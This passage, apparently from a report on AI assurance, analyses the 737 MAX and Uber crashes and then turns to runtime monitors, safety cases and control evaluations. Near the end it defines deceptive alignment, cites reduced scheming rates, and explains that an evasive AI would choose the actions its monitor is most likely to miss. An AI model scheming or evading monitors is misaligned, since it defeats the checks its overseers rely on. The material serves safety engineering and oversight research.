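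European aviation and rail rules also leave some checks to the companies themselves. But an employee who acts for the regulator still depends on the company for pay and promotion, and may face pressure to keep a late project moving. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has chapters on delegation and conflicts of interest. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

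The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is a political document as well as an investigation. It may also overstate the role of delegation. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, so even a completely independent assessor who followed that guidance could have accepted the same rating. Independence would have helped only if the assessor had also questioned whether real pilots behave as Boeing assumed.

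### What a checklist or a certifier might have found in the 737 MAX

This comparison is also analysis. Nobody would have filled in ALTAI for MCAS, because MCAS was ordinary software, not AI. If Boeing had used the checklist anyway, the questions on transparency and human oversight would have been the most useful. The answer to whether users understood the system and its limits was clearly no, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and the crews had to control a function they didn't know existed.

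The existing certification rules would have forced a redesign if the hazard had been rated correctly. Because the rating was wrong, the relevant rule did not apply, and later steps in the process could be thorough and still not correct the problem. A reviewer could have caught the error by asking what would happen if the single sensor failed and the pilots did not respond as expected.

Both ALTAI and the certification guidance could have missed the combined effect of the alarms. Boeing could truthfully have answered ALTAI's question about whether people can intervene by citing the switches, and the certification guidance allowed the company to assume that pilots would use them. Only an experiment with ordinary crews and a realistic sensor failure would have been likely to show the problem. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that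 the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

The FAA (2021) review of the redesign listed the single sensor, the repeated commands, MCAS's authority over the stabiliser, and the crew's recognition and response as separate safety issues. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

### The claim about DO-178's record

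Levy and Perl present DO-178, the standard for airborne software, as a model for AI regulation. They write that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under it. The 737 MAX looks like an obvious counterexample, because software pushed down the noses of both planes that crashed.

Defenders of the claim can argue that MCAS met its requirements, since it moved the stabiliser when it received a high reading. DO-178 covers whether code meets its requirements, while the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft set those requirements under a separate guideline. On this view, the crashes resulted from faulty requirements rather than faulty code, a distinction that can preserve the claim but does not make passengers any safer.

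The 737 MAX's display software differed from the approved design, whether the mistake lay in the code or in the instructions to the supplier. The design included an alert on every aircraft when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the software showed this alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service. Boeing then decided that the missing alert was not a safety issue and left the correction for a later update. The display error did not push the nose down, but it made the bad sensor harder for Lion Air's mechanics to find after the flight before the crash.

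The record is still good evidence that careful developers can turn requirements into reliable code. It is weaker evidence that certified aircraft functions are safe, and it applies poorly to learned components. Nobody can fully specify how to recognise a person with a bicycle, so after an accident nobody can cleanly determine whether the requirement or the network was at fault. In Tempe, the code that discarded the woman's past positions worked as designed. If MCAS does not count as a software failure because it worked as designed, much of Uber's software would not count either. A regulator who wants a meaningful record for AI should therefore count accidents by what the whole system did.

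### Who answered for the deaths

An Arizona prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

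The prosecution matches the probable cause but reflects only part of what the NTSB found. Uber had removed the second employee, switched off Volvo's braking and delayed its own, and each decision left more of the work to the person at the wheel. She was the one with a clearly assigned duty. The company had no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risk, so no manager had signed off on the combined effect of those decisions.

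In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The charge was that Boeing had misrepresented how MCAS worked to the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. It did not concern the single sensor or the hazard rating. In March 2022, a jury acquitted a former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors charged.

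The department concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025, the two sides reached a new agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and let it avoid prosecution. The same judge dismissed the charge that November. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but held that he had no power to refuse it, and victims' families challenged the decision in a federal appeals court. Boeing has no criminal conviction for the crashes. In civil court, it accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight.

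Unlike Uber, Boeing had many signatures, including those of its delegates, who signed for compliance, and the FAA, which issued the certificate. But the FAA relied on Boeing's analysis, Boeing relied on the FAA's guidance about pilots, and that guidance assumed pilots would react correctly. Everyone could defer to someone else's judgement, and the pilots had the least information. A signature is more useful if it records which assumptions the signer accepted and on what evidence. Someone would then have been responsible for the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem at once, and a reviewer could have asked that person for a test.

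Investigators' reports can establish much of this afterwards, but the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages. Victims therefore have to gather their own evidence, much of which the manufacturer holds. The EU's new product liability rules should make this easier.

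## Runtime checks and safety arguments around an untrusted AI component

The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking, which might have saved the pedestrian if Uber had not switched it off. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should rely on separate safeguards like this instead of trying to make the AI itself trustworthy. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have both worked on critical software for decades.

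### Safe use of AI instead of safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "safe AI", where developers try to improve the model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests, from "safe use of AI". In the second approach, developers treat the model as a black box that might do anything, and design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do no harm. The safety argument then doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so developers don't have to explain its weights.

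The reasoning behind runtime checks comes from conventional software. To assure a critical part, engineers need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Nobody knows this about a large neural network, and testing can't make up for that lack of knowledge when failures must be extremely rare. Safety therefore has to rest on something else, preferably a program simple enough to understand completely.

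How far this works depends on how much of the system is AI.

| Role of the AI | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives, while ordinary software does much of the rest | Self-driving car | Ordinary software can check actions, but perception is harder |
| Makes a system with one purpose possible | Logistics planner | Checks based on the system's known hazards |
| Provides nearly every function | Service built on a language model | Ordinary software for some outputs, more AI for others |
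| Does whatever the user asks | General AI agent | Often nothing reliable |

Assurance weakens down the table because there is less ordinary engineering to rely on and the system's purpose is vaguer. A logistics planner has a known job, so engineers can list its hazards and work out how rare each must be. They have no such list for an agent that does tasks as different as booking flights and writing software. Such an agent can also cause harm without malfunctioning, for example by correctly explaining how to make a biological weapon.

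Developers of language-model products also tend to build protection into the model, through further training or careful instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this protection to remain imperfect because such models have huge numbers of defects, each too rare to find.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor needs its own information about the situation, a limit to compare it with, and a safe action to take if the system crosses the limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls such a monitor a *guard* and gives the example of a drone that must stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes control if the drone leaves the block. Inside the block, the AI can fly the drone freely. To show that the drone stays in its block, engineers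 have to assure only the two conventional systems and the mechanism that transfers control from the AI.

Designers can sometimes change a system's task so that a simple monitor is enough. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, for example, doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

The most serious objection to relying on a runtime monitor is that, in a car on a public road, the monitor itself depends on AI. It can easily check a planned manoeuvre against a map of the surrounding cars and people, but an AI perception system produces that map. If the system misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path straight through them. A monitor with its own cameras would need its own AI to interpret the images, and engineers would then have to assure that AI too.

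The alternative is a crude monitor without AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, though Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge its limits. The American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Sudden braking can also cause an accident.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining both kinds in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift too far, and a shutdown system stops the reactor as a last resort. In a car, one AI would drive, a differently designed AI would watch for danger, and a simple emergency system would act last. For the second AI, developers would only need to show that it makes emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. But the emergency system must still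 handle every serious hazard, and nobody has shown that one without AI could do so in city traffic. They accept that such systems also need some trust in the AI.

### What a monitor buys

Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error on one demand in 1,000, and its monitor misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through on

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of multiplication naive, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. What matters is the share of the AI's own errors that the monitor misses:

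| Share of the AI's errors that the monitor misses | Demands on which a dangerous error gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent failures) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Ordinary tests can easily hide the difference. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because of fog. The AI errs on 9% of the hard demands and on one in 10,000 of the others, or about one in 1,000 overall. The monitor would miss half of all errors in fog and one in 200 otherwise. A tester who planted errors in randomly chosen demands would correctly report that it misses about one in 100. But the AI's real errors happen mostly in fog, so the rate at which they get through is

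0.01 × 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00045,

or about one demand in 2,200. The monitor has roughly halved the danger, not cut it by a factor of 100. The correlation between the two kinds of failure in this example is only about 0.14.

The engineers could test the monitor on the AI's real errors instead. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one error in 100, they would need it to catch about 300 in a row. If the AI makes one error per 1,000 demands, collecting that many would take about 300,000 demands. Testing the whole system directly against a limit of one failure per 100,000 demands would take just as many.

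A monitor therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other reasons to trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If careful conventional development has already made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long again. Engineers can gain this prior confidence in a simple monitor, but probably not in a second neural network.

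Using a different AI as the monitor may help less than it seems. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

Monitors also raise false alarms. If this one intervened needlessly on one demand in 1,000, about half of its interventions would be mistakes. That might not matter for a drone that can hover, but it matters for a car, as SMIRK's safety cage showed when it rejected real pedestrians along with the plain shapes.

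### A collision-avoidance network whose errors are all known

Engineers can avoid the independence problem if they know every error a network will make. The Safety Net developed at the German Aerospace Center pairs a collision-avoidance network with a stored list of corrections, and it comes close to meeting this condition. Christensen and colleagues built two Safety Nets, based on the simplified open-source systems HCAS and VCAS.

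| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the pilot | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the original tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The team trained and tested the networks on the same data because the aim was to memorise a finite table, though this would normally be a serious mistake. Of the several network designs they tried, those with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. The choice of design affected only the amount of memory needed, because a worse network needs a longer list of corrections. On a workstation, both systems produced an answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while a collision-avoidance system updates its advice about once a second.

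The study also addresses one of EASA's hardest requirements, a numerical bound on how much worse a network could perform on new inputs. Here the bound is zero because every permitted input is in the table. Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet this and several other objectives by design, though no authority has approved a Safety Net.

The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table, so in flight the system uses the nearest listed situation. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, the true direction can be up to 4.5 degrees from the value the system uses. The original tables blend neighbouring entries, so the Safety Net's advice may differ from theirs between the listed points. An earlier study of the idea proved agreement across continuous ranges, but only for a small part of the problem.

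HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at about 220 km/h, which is one reason why a full version would be so much larger.

The method can't help a camera that has to find pedestrians, because nobody can write a table of right answers for it.

### Four questions and a more sceptical safety case

A monitor is only one part of a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask four questions about the whole:

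- *What is the system?* For the grid company's switching adviser, the answer includes the control room, its staff, the protective relays and the way the supplier distributes updates. The network alone is too narrow.
- *How good does it have to be?* This is a social and political question as well as a technical one, because the people who bear a risk may not be those who benefit.
- *What is the impact of criticality on system development?* Developers can't reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours by trying harder with everyday methods. They need different methods.
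- *How much should we trust it?* A system's failure rate is separate from people's confidence in the estimate. The confidence they need depends on the decision, including how soon they would notice a bad one and whether they could reverse it.

The paper examines the safety policies of companies and governments for the most advanced AI. None of these policies mentioned monitors or layered protection. They relied on adversarial testing and on adjusting the model. The only proposal that went further, in the paper's view, was Guaranteed Safe AI, which covered just three of the eight steps the paper lists for developing a critical system. It left out hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements address every hazard, which the paper considers among the steps most likely to go wrong.

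Their own method, *Assurance 2.0*, is a stricter kind of safety case. Its arguments use only five kinds of step: making a claim more concrete, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating a result, or bringing in evidence. Each step should normally be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be. For example, dividing "the adviser is safe" into claims about storms, maintenance and normal days leaves a gap in the argument unless a further claim states that these cover every condition.

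The method also requires the author to write down doubts about the argument. A *defeater* is a claim that some part of the argument is wrong, and the author must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that an assessor can see what the author considered. A finished argument should be *indefeasible*, which means the author can't think of any new information that would change their mind.

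Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Suppose a company claims that its monitor misses at most one error in 100, and the monitor catches all ten errors in a test. That result has a 90% chance if the miss rate is one in 100 and a 60% chance if it is one in 20, so it is weak evidence for the claim. If the test had 50 errors and the monitor caught them all, the chances would be 61% and 8%, which is much stronger evidence.

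These rules respond to the common criticism that a safety case can persuade people without being sound. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how writing a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) strongly favour safety cases, but in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* they concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work.

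Assurance 2.0 should make bad arguments easier to find, but people still have to think of the doubts. An author at Boeing could have written the defeater "pilots may not recognise the movement while other alarms are sounding", and would then have needed a realistic test to refute it. If nobody had thought of the alarms, the argument could have looked indefeasible. The method therefore depends on reviewers who want to find faults and know enough about real cockpits to do so.

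### Ethics and safety in one argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York try to bring trustworthiness and safety together in one argument. It is "balanced" because it weighs safety against other ethical concerns, "integrated" because it links social and technical claims, and "grounded" because it builds on established safety practice. The argument has four main parts, and the lower ones support those above.

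| Part of the argument | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared |
| The whole system | The system stays safe both inside and outside its planned operating conditions |
| A model with one purpose | The model meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, as in AMLAS |
| A general-purpose model | Its capabilities do not lead to unacceptable outcomes |

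One of their examples shows how a hazard can shape a model's training. A system that recommends treatment for sepsis could harm patients by recommending a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians had made such a change in 3%. The developers added a penalty for these changes and retrained the model, which reduced its rate to 8%. This is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the developers would have to explain in a safety case why the difference is acceptable.

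For the ethics part, Habli and colleagues draw on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The developer must also show that no group bears risk without any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and must justify any compromises. One of their examples is a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed. If it sent video to a support team, the team could notice a fall sooner but would also see the user undressed.

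SMIRK is a useful test of whether this reconciles the two traditions. It met its safety case's average limit on missed pedestrians, but the results imply that it missed the road worker more often than that limit allows. Under the York argument, the developers would have to defend how the risk was shared, so a good average would not be enough. Fairness could therefore block approval, which it can't do if it is assessed in a separate questionnaire. The developers would also have to trace the problem to a cause they could fix, such as the lack of work clothes in the training data.

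The reconciliation is still incomplete. The argument allows compromises but gives no common scale for weighing them, so two honest assessors could disagree about how much privacy to give up for a safer robot. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. The pattern also leaves others to decide which risks are "tolerable". If a regulator sets that limit first, the developer can't use a system's benefits to excuse a dangerous fault. If the developer sets it, the argument could have the same weakness as the tiered certificate that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose.

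Habli and colleagues recommend runtime monitors in the system part, but note that a monitor usually can't measure how well an image classifier is performing, because the correct answer isn't available on board. Each of their examples illustrates one part of the argument, and they call urgently for complete safety cases from real systems.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers of advanced general-purpose models have also adopted the term "safety case", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention it in their safety policies. According to an influential 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, a developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first argument is the simplest, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

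Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this work has borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and is maintained until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs when a model is finished, to show that tests found nothing dangerous enough to stop its release. Aircraft, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they passed their test flights.

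They sketch an alternative using two hazardous events: *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer would gather evidence from training, release and later use. To limit help with weapons, for instance, it would first consider what the training data contains, then train the model to refuse, then add further safeguards. A named person would accept the remaining risk.

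This would make responsibility clearer, but the layers may not be independent. A cleverly worded request that gets past the trained refusal might get past the next safeguard too. The sketch gives no limit for either event, and the three acknowledge that advanced AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive such limits.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Greenblatt argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair answer in principle, but it is less reassuring when a company has already decided to release its model and needs a document to support the decision.

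Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer something more practical, a set of reusable templates. The team, mostly from the Australian research organisation Data61, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence in them into types. They then wrote patterns for four recurring problems:

- Developers discover what a model can do only after training it.
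- No agreed right answer exists to test against.
- The model keeps changing after approval.
- The decision depends on a threshold, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

The third problem affects many companies that use AI, because their product depends on another firm's model. If the supplier updates that model without notice, the old evidence may no longer apply, so the templates state what should trigger a review. Lee and colleagues also propose software to help developers build a safety case, help assessors check it and keep a register of approved versions.

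When a task has no right answer, the developer can argue that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. The team applied its approach to a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, a task on which experts can reasonably disagree. This comparison is often the best evidence available, but its value depends on the quality of the baseline. If the human evaluators favoured large firms, an AI that favoured them equally would pass.

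Lee and colleagues accept arguments that generalise from samples, while Assurance 2.0 favours deductive ones. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a deductive argument about a language model has to include a claim such as "the test questions represent what users will ask", and the evidence for that claim will be a sample. Writing the claim down at least gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

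Ordinary software can check some AI work much more firmly. In a study of engineering for an aircraft wing spar, Tan let an AI write the program that defines the spar's shape and accepted the program only after it passed 23 automatic checks. The stress figures also looked good, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so Tan left the stress criteria to an engineer's judgement. Tan also warns that even a checker that works perfectly can miss part of what the engineers wanted if they didn't write it down correctly.

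### Alignment and advanced AI

Besides recommending monitors, Bloomfield and Rushby call "aligning" opaque models an intractable problem. They regard the threat from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) as remote, and they think attention to such existential risks distracts from harms that slightly better versions of existing systems could cause. Many AI researchers reject these views.

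Alignment clearly helps. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which further training reduced a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But anything close to 1% is still far too high for a safety-critical system. Alignment can reduce the number of errors a monitor has to catch, but it can't yet replace the monitor.

Bloomfield and Rushby's forecast that the existential threat from AI is remote is weak support for policy. In October 2025, they wrote that existing technology was a long way from real intelligence, but in their 2024 report they had called the timing of true general intelligence unknowable, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast. Habli and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that the rapid growth in AI's capabilities was slowing. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that an existential threat would call for massive assurance even if its probability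 were low.

The engineering advice doesn't depend on the forecast. If an AI writes a mathematical proof for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically, readers don't have to trust the AI, however capable it is. This works because mathematics has an exact standard for a valid proof, but most of the jobs people give to AI agents have no such standard.

More capable AI also makes the monitor's task harder. The calculation of one error in 100,000 assumed that the AI's errors were accidental. A system trying to avoid detection would choose the actions its monitor was most likely to miss, and the monitor could then catch almost nothing, as in the bottom row of the table. A developer would therefore have to test the monitor against a model that deliberately tries to evade it. Some of the safety cases that Lee and colleagues discuss already rely on such tests, known as control evaluations.
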